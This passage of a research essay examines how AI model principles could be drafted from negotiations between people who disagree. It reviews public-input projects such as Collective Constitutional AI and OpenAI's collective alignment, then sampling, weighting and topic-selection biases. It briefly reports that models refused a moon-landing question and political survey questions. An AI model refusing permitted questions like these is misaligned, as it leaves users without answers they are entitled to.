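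*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) includes a useful method for revising a flawed principle. Its instructions to a model list the cases that the principle gets wrong and the cases it gets right, and the revision must fix the wrong cases without changing the result in any of the right ones.

People who took no part in the negotiations then judge the clause next to its rivals. They haven't heard the conversations, so they should also read the main reasons for and against each clause. Suppose 70% of this new sample would accept plain position 3 and 68% would accept the election clause, but only 41% of people whose first mark was 4 or 5 would accept plain position 3, while at least 66% of every group would accept the election clause. Plain position 3 is then slightly ahead on overall acceptance, but the election clause is far ahead when the two are compared by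 acceptance in their least satisfied group.

Finally, the organiser publishes the dissent with the clause, including how many people refused the clause, where they started on the scale, and their reasons in their own words. Miriam's view that an assistant should answer or stay out of it belongs there, as do the reasons of the 30 pairs that failed to agree.

### Votes and group dialogues

No developer appears to have written principles from two-person negotiations. The nearest projects used votes or group dialogue.

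Konya and colleagues wrote guidelines for how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. They used Remesh, a platform where people answer open questions in writing and vote on each other's answers. Participants can't vote on all of the hundreds of answers, so a model estimates the missing votes. For each topic, 200 to 300 Americans learned about the issue and discussed it on the platform. GPT-4 turned the most widely supported answers into 30 to 40 clauses, from which the organisers chose 7 to 15. Experts then improved the text. For example, a doctor's feedback on a clause that mentioned "trusted sources" led to a ranking that put medical society guidelines first and doctors' opinions last. A second group commented on the draft, and a new sample of about 1,000 people voted on the final version.

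Each topic took two weeks, more than 1,500 people and about $10,000. Support was 75% for the medical guidelines, 78% for those on vaccines and 81% for those on wars, and at least 70% in every demographic group. But people voted on a single text without seeing an alternative. Support also rose after they had judged the clauses one by one, so the result depends partly on when people are asked. The project was part of an OpenAI programme on democratic input, though Konya and colleagues present it as a proof of concept and don't report that OpenAI adopted the guidelines. *Chain of Alignment* (2024), a follow-up, combines public will with rules from experts.

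Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, which runs public consultations on AI, trained a model on principles chosen by the public. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes how 1,002 American adults proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals on Polis. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and rules that training could not put into effect, 275 statements remained. The voting revealed two opinion groups. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying its agreement rates in the two groups, so 95% in one and 60% in the other gave 0.57. They set the cut-off at 0.723 to match the number of ideas in Anthropic's own constitution, which was 95. To reach that score, a statement needed at least about 72% agreement in each group.

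The researchers merged similar statements by hand and reworded them as instructions for choosing between answers. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful", which turns a minimum standard into something to maximise. They then trained two models that differed only in their constitution. About half the ideas appeared in both constitutions, but the public one put more weight on objectivity and accessibility. The two models did equally well on language and maths tests, and human raters saw little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. The model with the public constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested.

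Anthropic's 2023 announcement, *Collective Constitutional AI*, describes the project as an experiment. Anthropic's staff wrote the company's 2026 constitution, with contributions from external reviewers and Claude models. The company's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* reports dialogues with scholars and clergy from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups and expresses the hope that these dialogues might inform the constitution, but doesn't mention a public vote. *Alignment Assemblies*, by Anthropic's partner in the 2023 project, the Collective Intelligence Project, lists further consultations from 2023 with OpenAI, Taiwan's digital ministry and Creative Commons.

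OpenAI started with people's judgments of answers and derived rules from them. In its 19-country review, described in *Collective alignment* (2025), participants ranked four answers to each prompt and explained their choices. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed mainly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

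To close these gaps, OpenAI had a model propose and test edits to the Spec. Separately, a researcher read people's judgments and proposed edits. In one conversation, the researcher saw that people would want the assistant to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated version missed. OpenAI adopted only some of the edits and did not check the final proposals with participants. It also notes that participants had judged answers in isolation, without weighing broader risks such as political persuasion at scale.

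OpenAI researchers have since released the criteria that participants wrote and rated. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes these criteria as a way to see why people preferred an answer. OpenAI says it is still investing in this kind of public input.

### What pairs would add and lose

Voting works well for finding rules that nearly everyone accepts, but contested rules tend to drop out. If one opinion group wanted the AI to give only facts and the other wanted it to give a verdict, neither rule would pass the cut-off that Huang and colleagues used, and the constitution would have no rule on that question. Konya and colleagues concede that their process doesn't directly handle issues where people disagree but somebody has to decide.

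Pairs could negotiate over the statements that fail. Daniel can propose a new rule on Polis, but he needs a conversation to ask Ruth what change would make her accept it. The election condition came from that kind of question. Pairs also have to weigh one aim against another, whereas Huang and colleagues left conflicts between principles for the model to resolve.

Negotiation covers fewer issues than voting. At the $21 a pair estimated earlier, $10,000 buys about 476 negotiations on one question, while a similar number of people on Polis voted on 275 statements. Negotiating partners can also pressure each other. Konya and colleagues kept people from interacting directly because they think this reduces bias. It seems sensible to vote on many statements first and save negotiation for the few that divide people.

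### When models supply the reasons or do the arguing

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a way to get principles that takes less work, because it infers them from choices people have already made between answers. A language model suggests principles that could explain those choices. The method then groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, and tests how well the principles let a model reproduce the original choices.

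*Democratic ICAI* (Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues, 2026) adds a debate in which simulated personas give competing reasons for each choice. On benchmarks of creative work, the method predicted preferences better on average than earlier methods, and language models preferred the constitutions it produced. But nobody voted, and models generated the reasons. If Ruth picks a facts-only answer, the personas might attribute her choice to a fear of swaying elections or a dislike of long answers, whereas a negotiation transcript contains her own explanation.

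*Beyond Preferences* (2026) uses people's stated reasons as well as their choices. When participants rated its principles one at a time, their ratings did not differ significantly from those for the *Inverse Constitutional AI* principles on six of seven measures. Factuality ranked tenth among the 20 principles, although it had been important when people compared whole constitutions. The new sample in the drafting procedure should therefore judge each clause both alone and within the full text.

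Models can also argue for people who don't have time to take part. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), each of 746 Americans had an agent that interviewed them and then represented them in a discussion with other agents. Another model wrote the resulting policy. People rated their satisfaction at 6.9 out of 10, compared with 7.6 when they joined the agents' discussion themselves and 6.1 when one model interviewed them and wrote the policy alone.

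People might tell their agents to demand more than they want. Anthis and colleagues tested this in 5,947 discussions on behalf of simulated people, in which five agents divided a budget among four priorities. Some agents gave no figures, some gave the person's preferred figures, and some exaggerated them. Exaggeration brought more influence than giving no figures but less than giving accurate ones. In a second experiment, with only Gemini models as agents, the final budget scored 75.9 out of 100 for matching the person's preferences with accurate figures, 75.6 with exaggerated ones and 73.5 with none. The difference between the first two scores was not significant.

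Overstating demands therefore had no advantage over stating them plainly. Agents did gain influence when instructed to be less cooperative or to write longer messages, and anyone can give such instructions. The result may not carry over to Ruth and Daniel, because a model wrote the final budget in these experiments. Two negotiators need each other's consent, so a bluff could win a concession or end the talks.

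### The same words, different behaviour

Anthis and colleagues chose budgets because written policies had produced too little disagreement. In 1,000 earlier discussions, simulated people drafted rules for groups of AI agents that work together, and every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the participants already agreed. The simulated people found the rule they most wanted in their own group's policy 90% of the time, and in a policy that another group had written without them 69% of the time.

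The main weakness of agreed text is that general rules are easy to agree on because each person can fill in the details. Ruth and Daniel can sign the same clause while expecting different answers, as they did over rebuttals. The model that applies the clause then adds its own interpretation. OpenAI acknowledges that the rankings in its study depended partly on which model applied the Model Spec. For example, a sentence on fulfilling requests from across the opinion spectrum could be read in many ways and lead to different rankings.

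For example, Huang and colleagues trained a model on the public constitution, which included a principle asking for answers "as unbiased and objective as possible, regardless of topic". When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, this model explained the scientific consensus, while the model with Anthropic's constitution refused to answer. But on political survey questions, the public model seems to have refused more often, usually saying it preferred not to give subjective opinions. Both responses can count as objective. On rent caps, the same principle could produce position 1 or position 4, and the votes don't show which the public wanted.

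The researchers had no direct measure of whether the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) notes that no one had yet investigated how closely such a model follows a specific principle. It also cites research in which a few general principles made models relatively harmless, while specific ones were better for steering finer details of behaviour. How an assistant discusses rent caps is one of these finer details.

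The best protection is probably to make the cases part of the agreement. Ruth and Daniel would sign both the clause and the type of answer it requires for each of, say, ten user questions. Developers could then test the trained assistant on those ten questions and on new ones that other people had judged under the same clause.

### A constitution or a reward model

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that a constitution is more transparent than RLHF because the public can read and debate its principles, while raters' choices are opaque. Anthropic treats its constitution as the final authority on how Claude should behave, and says that publishing it lets people tell intended behaviour from unintended. Publishing a constitution does help people understand the developer's intentions, but it may not let them predict how the model will behave. Few readers of the public constitution, for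 example, would have predicted that it would lead to more refusals on politics. People can't read a reward model as they would a constitution, but anyone with access can give it two answers and see which scores higher.

Minority views can disappear under either method. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the collective constitutional process as a kind of majority rule. Multiplying agreement rates across opinion groups limits this, but a statement opposed by 14% of each of two groups would still pass, because 0.86 × 0.86 is 0.74, above the cut-off. A constitution keeps minority views only if someone writes them into it. A reward model that predicts each person's ratings keeps them until developers combine the scores, and developers can later combine the scores differently.

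*CoVal* shows how a shorter text can lose conditions. Its full version has about 15 criteria per prompt, some of them in conflict, and its core version has up to four compatible ones. For a question about universal basic income, the full version includes a criterion that the answer should stay neutral unless there is overwhelming evidence either way, much like a condition Ruth and Daniel might negotiate. The core version omits this condition and asks for thorough pros and cons.

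Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects dominant perspectives. Yet when 982 people ranked new answers, the full version matched the crowd's overall order on 75% of comparisons and the core version on 76%. This test can't detect much of what a minority has lost because it uses the crowd's average ranking, so the organiser should also check each clause against the rankings of the people who dissented.

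A constitution is easier to correct than a reward model. If the election clause is too broad, drafters can shorten its time limit from a month to a week and list the cases that now come out differently. To correct a reward model, developers need new comparisons, and they may not know which old ones caused the error. In both cases, they have to retrain the assistant and check for side effects. But a company can also rewrite a negotiated clause in an afternoon without asking anyone who negotiated it. Participants could guard against this by asking the developer, before they begin, to publish every later edit and to submit any edit that changes the result of an agreed case to a new sample of people.

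## How the choice of people and topics biases the data

A reward model or a constitution built on negotiations depends on who negotiated and what they discussed. Before Ruth and Daniel can declare a joint position, an organiser has to invite them, both have to accept, a matching rule has to pair them, and both have to stay to the end. People drop out at every stage, and those who leave often differ from those who remain.

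### Who is invited, and who accepts

Recruitment leaves out most of the population before any data is collected. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues) contains ratings of language models from 1,500 people born in 75 countries, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies. The researchers set quotas to balance participants across regions outside Britain and the United States. But they could invite only English speakers who had already joined the site, and the sample still leaned white, Western and educated.

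The wording of the invitation then affects who says yes. *Selecting Out of “Politics”* (Groenendyk, Krupnikov and colleagues, 2024) reports eight studies of how Americans respond to the label "political". In one, 861 people imagined being invited to a dinner where the guests would discuss either movies or politics. They had already said whether they enjoyed debating with family and friends or avoided disagreement. About 70% of those who enjoyed debate accepted, whatever the topic. Among those who avoided disagreement, 53% accepted the movie dinner and 31% accepted the political one.

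Conflict-averse people were no more likely to accept an invitation when the host said that he encouraged open-minded deliberation instead of arguing. In a follow-up check, the word "deliberative" led them to expect more contention. Naming a specific issue helped more. Groenendyk and colleagues asked conflict-averse people whether they would be comfortable discussing one randomly chosen topic, and 44% said yes for "politics", 57% for racial inequality and 76% for climate change. The difference between racial inequality and politics was not reliable. In another study, the most conflict-averse people reported more interest in politics when the question defined it as laws and policies, but not when the definition mentioned people debating them.

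Nobody in these studies went to a dinner or held a conversation, so the percentages may not match real behaviour. The results still suggest that an organiser should invite people to help decide how an AI assistant answers questions on a topic such as housing, and should avoid the words "political debate". The organiser must tell people before they consent that they will talk to someone who disagrees with them. Some will then drop out, and the organiser should record how many.

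The absence of conflict-averse people can distort the results even if the sample has the right mix of first marks. Suppose 1,000 people would mark position 5, half of them conflict-averse, and they agree to take part at the rates seen in the dinner experiment. Then 155 conflict-averse people and 350 others take part, so the conflict-averse make up 31% of the sample instead of 50%. If 80% of the conflict-averse and 40% of the others would accept position 3, the true share is 60%, but the sample gives 52%. To correct this, the organiser would have to measure conflict avoidance and know how common it is in the population. The sample would probably lose more women than men too, since women were less likely than men to choose the political option in 11 of 14 comparisons.

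### What it costs to bring in reluctant people

Blattner and Rasocha (2025), in *Breaking the Bubble*, measured in money how reluctant people were to discuss politics across the left–right divide. They recruited Brazilians through Facebook and Instagram advertisements for a study called "Life in Brazil", which didn't mention politics. More than 5,000 people completed the first survey, which included an unexpected offer of a paid 30-minute video call about politics with someone from the other side. Respondents said whether they would take part at various prices. The researchers designed the choices so that nobody could gain by misstating their price.

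On average, people wanted 45 reais (about $8.40) to talk about politics with an opponent. This was more than twice the sample's median hourly wage and about twice what they wanted for talking about politics with someone from their own side. When offered a bonus for accurate predictions, 63% thought a conversation with an opponent would end in a hostile confrontation, compared with 9% for a conversation with someone from their own side.

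The researchers then offered almost everyone 104 reais, roughly twice the daily minimum wage. Of the 2,539 people who reached this stage, 672 had asked for more, so they couldn't be assigned to a conversation. About 78% of those 672 were above the median on a measure of avoiding the other side, compared with 38% of the people for whom the offer was enough. About 70% of the 672 were women, compared with 56% of the other group. Even generous pay therefore left out many of the most reluctant people. The flat $20 an hour in the protocol for Ruth and Daniel would probably reach an even narrower group.

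Participants found their partners much more respectful than they had predicted. Of those assigned to a conversation, 89% stayed for at least the required 30 minutes, and more than 40% talked for over an hour. The conversations reduced hostility towards the other side, more than twice as much among people who started with above-median hostility. A sample of volunteers would therefore miss many of the people whose feelings change most. The experiment measured hostility and didn't ask pairs to agree on anything, so it is unknown whether the same people would also change their policy positions most.

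*Reducing Polarisation and Building Understanding* reports similar evidence from an American experiment, in which Tripodi, Luca Braghieri and Peter Schwardmann organised video conversations about political facts. Democrats and Republicans preferred like-minded partners because they expected discomfort or distrusted the other side. They enjoyed talking to people from the other party just as much as talking to people from their own, but learned slightly less. Tripodi attributes this to scepticism about opponents as sources of information, which is another reason to give both negotiators the same short text to read.

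An organiser with a fixed budget can recruit more pairs at low pay or fewer pairs at higher pay. Blattner and Rasocha calculated that, at any budget, modest payments reduced hostility more than recruiting volunteers did. The case for paying is at least as strong in preference research, because adding another thousand eager debaters would make the estimate more precise but no less biased.

Paid samples can also be unrepresentative. In the Brazilian study, 62% of participants had a university degree, compared with 25% of adults in Brazil. About 8% placed themselves in the political centre, compared with 22% of adults. The shortage of centrists was partly deliberate, because the researchers used quotas to invite similar numbers of people on the left and right.

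### Who can be matched

The size of the smaller side limits how many pairs of opponents can talk. Suppose 100 people accept, and 80 mark position 5 while 20 mark position 1. If each person talks once, the organiser can form only 20 pairs of opponents, which leaves 60 people at position 5 without a partner.

The mean first mark of all 100 people is

$$\frac{80\times5+20\times1}{100}=4.2$$

Among the 40 people who have a partner, the mean is 3.0. The mean treats the steps on the scale as equal, but the problem doesn't depend on that assumption, because the median of the full group is 5, while the matched group is split evenly between the two ends. Anyone who saw only the negotiation data would think the two camps were the same size.

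The organiser can correct this by *weighting*, which means counting some people's answers more than others'. Each person at position *k* gets the weight

$$w_k=\frac{\text{share of the full group at } k}{\text{share of the matched group at } k}$$

People at position 5 are 80% of the full group and 50% of the matched group, so each gets a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. People at position 1 each get a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The weighted mean of the first marks is 0.5 × 1.6 × 5 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 1 = 4.2, the same as in the full group.

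The organiser already knew everyone's first mark, so the weights are more useful for answers that only matched people gave. Suppose everyone who started at 5 moves to 4 after talking, and everyone who started at 1 moves to 2. The unweighted mean is still 3.0, but the weighted mean is 3.6. The weighted mean estimates what all 100 people would mark after a conversation with an opponent, as long as the organiser chose the 20 partners from position 5 at random. The first 20 to log in, for example, might differ from the other 60.

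Weighting also makes the estimate less precise, because a few people's answers now count for many. The usual approximation for the effective number of people is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2}$$

Here it gives 1,600/54.4, or about 29 people instead of 40, before any allowance for partners influencing each other.

### What weighting can't restore

Weighting can't turn the joint positions into an estimate of what the population wants. Each of the 20 pairs contains one person from position 5 and one from position 1, so every pair must get the same weight. If ten pairs settle on 2 and ten on 3, the average joint position is 2.5 with or without weights. That average describes how opponents settle, and it would be the same whether the population contained 20 or 20,000 people at position 5.

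If the organiser paired people at random from a large population with the same 80/20 split, 64% of pairs would be two people at position 5, 4% would be two people at position 1, and 32% would be opponents. If the organiser assumed that like-minded pairs would declare the position they share, the average joint position would be 0.64 × 5 + 0.04 × 1 + 0.32 × 2.5 = 4.04, far above the 2.5 from opponents alone. But most of the conversations behind that figure never took place, and two people who agree might talk each other into a different position.

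Weighting also can't make up for people who are missing altogether. If nobody who distrusts technology companies accepts the invitation, there are no answers from them to count more heavily. When some members of a group do take part, weighting works only if they resemble the members who stayed away. Adjusting the Brazilian sample for education alone, by counting each graduate as 0.4 of a person and everyone else as about two, would reduce the precision of its 2,539 participants to that of about 1,600. Even then, non-graduates who click on an advertisement and finish several surveys may not think like non-graduates who don't.

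The safest solution is to keep the first marks of all 100 people, including the 60 without partners, and use them to estimate what the population wants. The negotiations can show which positions opponents can accept. Deliberation via matching similarly counts everyone's individual vote as well as the pairs' choices.

### Who finishes, and who agrees

Studies of two-person conversations may lose most of their participants before anyone speaks. Santoro and Broockman (2022), in *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, paired Democrats with Republicans for short video calls. In their first experiment, 7,756 people completed the screening questionnaire and the researchers invited 4,506 of them. Of those invited, 986 entered the online conversation room and 478 began a conversation, about 6% of those screened. A conversation required working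 video and a partner from the other party who was online at the same time, so some of the people who dropped out had not changed their minds about taking part.

The topic may also affect who starts a conversation. In the second experiment, people asked to discuss what they disliked about the other party were less likely to begin a conversation than people asked to describe their perfect day without being told their partner's party. This was one comparison among several, and the conditions didn't differ clearly overall. Still, an organiser who compares topics should check whether the same kinds of people went on to talk about each one.

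Failed negotiations remove still more people from the joint positions. Suppose 18 of the 20 pairs in the matching example finish and 12 agree:

| Stage | People who first marked 5 | People who first marked 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a first mark | 80 | 20 |
| Had a partner | 20 | 20 |
| Finished | 18 | 18 |
| Agreed | 12 | 12 |

Only 15% of people at position 5 contributed to a joint position, compared with 60% of people at position 1. If the organiser published only the agreements, nobody could detect this difference from the data.

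### Whether the mix of people changes the model

These biases matter only if models trained on different people's judgments behave differently. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* with 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person scored a model's answers to five gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, giving 27,375 ratings.

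The researchers then trained separate versions of seven models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. GPT-4o mini scored the new answers, and its scores agreed with human experts 85% of the time.

| Training ratings compared | Quality scored | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals minus conservatives | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White minus Black raters | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
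| Women minus men | Toxicity | −0.035 |

All three differences were statistically significant, but they don't show that one group gives better feedback. Conservative and Black raters had found the original answers more emotionally aware, so training on their ratings may have changed the models less. The scores also depend on what GPT-4o mini rates as emotionally aware.

How the researchers handled disagreement between raters mattered more than the raters' gender. Training on every toxicity rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 compared with the untrained model, while training on majority verdicts reduced it by 0.158. That gap of 0.084 is more than twice the difference between training on women's and men's ratings, though part of it may come from the amount of data, because a majority vote turns several ratings into one. People within each group also often disagreed about toxicity (Krippendorff's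 alpha was between 0.33 and 0.44), so an organiser who fills demographic quotas can still end up with an unusual set of opinions.

Kirk and colleagues had earlier studied who benefits when a small group chooses a model for everyone. They repeatedly drew groups from their American sample, let each group pick its favourite from 21 models, and measured how the wider sample had rated that model. Groups of 100 men tended to choose models that the wider sample liked less than those chosen by representative groups of the same size. Groups of 100 white people chose models with good average ratings across the whole sample, but those averages hid the fact that non-white participants were worse off.

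The models in that study date from 2023 and have since been replaced, but the problem doesn't depend on which models are used. It also applies to pairs. Matching people who disagree ensures that the conversation includes two positions, but the two people may still have led similar lives. Ruth and Daniel are far apart on the scale, yet both could be graduates from the same city who use an assistant at work. Nobody appears to have trained models on negotiations from differently composed sets of pairs, so the size of this effect is unknown.

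### Whether the topic matters

In their second experiment, Santoro and Broockman randomly assigned conversation topics. Some pairs talked about their perfect day, knowing that their partner supported the other party. Others discussed what they liked about their own party or disliked about the other one. The perfect-day group became warmer towards the other party's voters by 0.41 standard deviations, compared with people who discussed the same topic without being told their partner's party. Neither political topic had a statistically significant effect. In the first experiment, the gain from the perfect-day conversation had disappeared three months later.

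Houghton, Cooney and Watts (2026), in *The Role of Topic Choice in Cross-Partisan Conversation*, used a wider range of topics. They had Republicans and Democrats discuss 10 topics by video, chosen from a pool of 174 that people had rated. Some topics reduced dislike of the other party more than others. But the researchers could not predict which conversations would go well from any measure of how political the topic was, and the topic explained only 1 to 2% of the variation in outcomes. Conversations went better when people felt that their partner had listened and considered their perspective. This is a correlation, so liking their partner may also have made people feel heard.

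The two studies' results are more compatible than they look. If two groups of equal size differ by 0.41 standard deviations, group membership explains only about 4% of the variation between people. A topic can therefore change the average noticeably even when most of the variation is between conversations on the same topic.

However, both studies mainly measured how people felt about their opponents. Ruth might refuse position 4 or accept position 3 whether or not she likes Daniel. Santoro and Broockman also asked about policy views and found no reliable change, but they never asked a pair to agree on a policy. Neither study can therefore show which topics are easy to settle.

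### How the mix of topics changes the headline

Suppose pairs reach agreement 90% of the time on easy topics and 30% of the time on hard ones. If 70% of the negotiations are about easy topics, the overall agreement rate is

$$0.7\times90\%+0.3\times30\%=72\%$$

If only 30% are about easy topics, it is 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 30% = 48%. Only the organiser's list of topics has changed between the two cases, not the people or the conversations.

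Real differences between topics may be smaller than these invented ones. If half the negotiations were easy and half were hard, agreement rates of 90% and 30% would mean that the topic explained about 38% of the variation in whether pairs agreed. If the topic explained only 2%, the upper figure that Houghton and colleagues found for feelings, and the overall rate stayed at 60%, the rates would be about 67% and 53%. Reducing the share of easy negotiations from 70% to 30% would then lower the overall rate from 63% to 57%. Until somebody measures agreement on a range of topics, an organiser can't know which case is more realistic.

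Reporting the agreement rate for each topic solves the problem, however large the differences are. Readers can then weight the topics to suit their purpose, for example by how often users ask an assistant about each one. But those weights also depend on which users the organiser counts. In the PRISM conversations, women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did, older people asked about elections more than younger people, and Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region. A list drawn from American users' questions would contain too many about abortion for an assistant with users worldwide.

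Moral conviction could make some topics harder to agree on. Ruth may trade away a facts-only answer if she merely prefers it, but if she believes it is wrong for a company's product to influence a vote, she may feel that any compromise makes her complicit. Pairs can still agree on moral issues, and those that Niella and Hodges studied did so more often than outsiders predicted. Conviction also varies between people on the same topic, and Daniel may see this one as a matter of convenience.

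The organiser should therefore avoid sorting topics into "moral" and "ordinary" in advance. After the first mark, each person can say how far they see their position as a matter of right and wrong. The organiser can then compare pairs on the same topic in which neither person, one person or both hold a strong moral conviction. If conviction lowers the agreement rate, the overall rate depends on the mix of people as well as the mix of topics.

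### Topics that never reach a negotiation

Some topics drop out of the data because no two participants disagree enough to be paired. In *Conditional Endorsement*, 99.5% of the simulated Canadian adults' support ratings were in the upper half of the scale. Two agents counted as opponents on a policy only if one gave it low ratings for support, effectiveness and personal benefit and the other gave it high ratings for all three. This rule produced pairs on 9 of the 20 policies. A looser rule, such as requiring different ratings for support alone, might have produced pairs on more.

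The reported agreement rate depends on how an organiser counts uncontested policies. Suppose nine of 20 policies are contested, and pairs reach agreement on those 40% of the time. A report on the nine alone would give a rate of 40%. If it treated the other 11 as settled and gave all 20 equal weight, the rate would be (11 + 9 × 0.4)/20 = 73%. Either rate could be useful, but only the first measures how often pairs agree on contested policies.

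When opponents are scarce, researchers are also pushed to use the same people repeatedly. Only about 315 of the more than 63,000 support ratings were low, but each of the 1,533 dialogues needed one, so the researchers must have used each low rating about five times or more on average. They also favoured the pairs whose ratings were furthest apart. Software can repeat an argument without getting tired, but a person with a rare view would have to make the same case to one opponent after another, and the data would depend heavily on how well that person argued.

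Whoever writes the list of options has a similar influence in group voting. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations with at least 100 participants each. The organisers wrote the opening statements, decided how strictly to screen participants' additions, and controlled who heard about the conversation. Participants had access to less than half of the statements eventually produced, and they responded to more statements when the number remaining seemed manageable.

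The Polis software always reports between two and five opinion groups, however many there really are, and nobody can exactly reproduce its final grouping from the published votes. The two groups in the *Collective Constitutional AI* project may therefore partly reflect how Polis sorts people. Gelauff recommends that organisers analyse the votes again after a conversation closes. The same advice applies to negotiation data, because a different rule for matching people or a different definition of an opponent could change which topics appear contested.

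### What a dataset should disclose

Some existing projects already publish much of what is needed. Kirk and colleagues link each rating to a participant's profile and describe how they recruited the sample. Houghton and colleagues released the text of their topics, data from people who answered the questions twice without a conversation, a comparison of those who left with those who stayed, and a version of their results that makes pessimistic assumptions about the people who left. For two-person negotiations, a dataset should include:

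- the invitation, where it appeared, and the point at which people learned that they would talk to an opponent;
- the pay and the conditions for receiving it;
- the number of people at every stage, from invitation to agreement, split by first mark wherever it is known;
- participants' backgrounds, including conflict avoidance, next to figures for the population they are meant to represent;
- the matching rule, both first marks in every pair, and the first marks of everyone who had no partner;
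- any weights, the population figures used to calculate them, and the effective number of people after weighting;
- the full pool of topics, the reason for each choice, and the topics for which no opponents could be found;
- the scale, the default and the number of pairs for each topic, with a separate agreement rate for each;
- the negotiations that failed, with each person's private marks and reasons.

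A transcript about a contested issue, attached to someone's age, religion and town, could identify them to an employer or a neighbour, so not all of this data should be public. Kirk and colleagues removed names and forbade users of their data from trying to identify participants, but they acknowledge that privacy risks remain. An organiser could publish the counts, marks and broad age groups, and give the transcripts only to researchers who sign an agreement. The organiser should explain these arrangements before people consent, because some will refuse once they know who may read the conversation, and should count those who refuse among the people lost from the sample.
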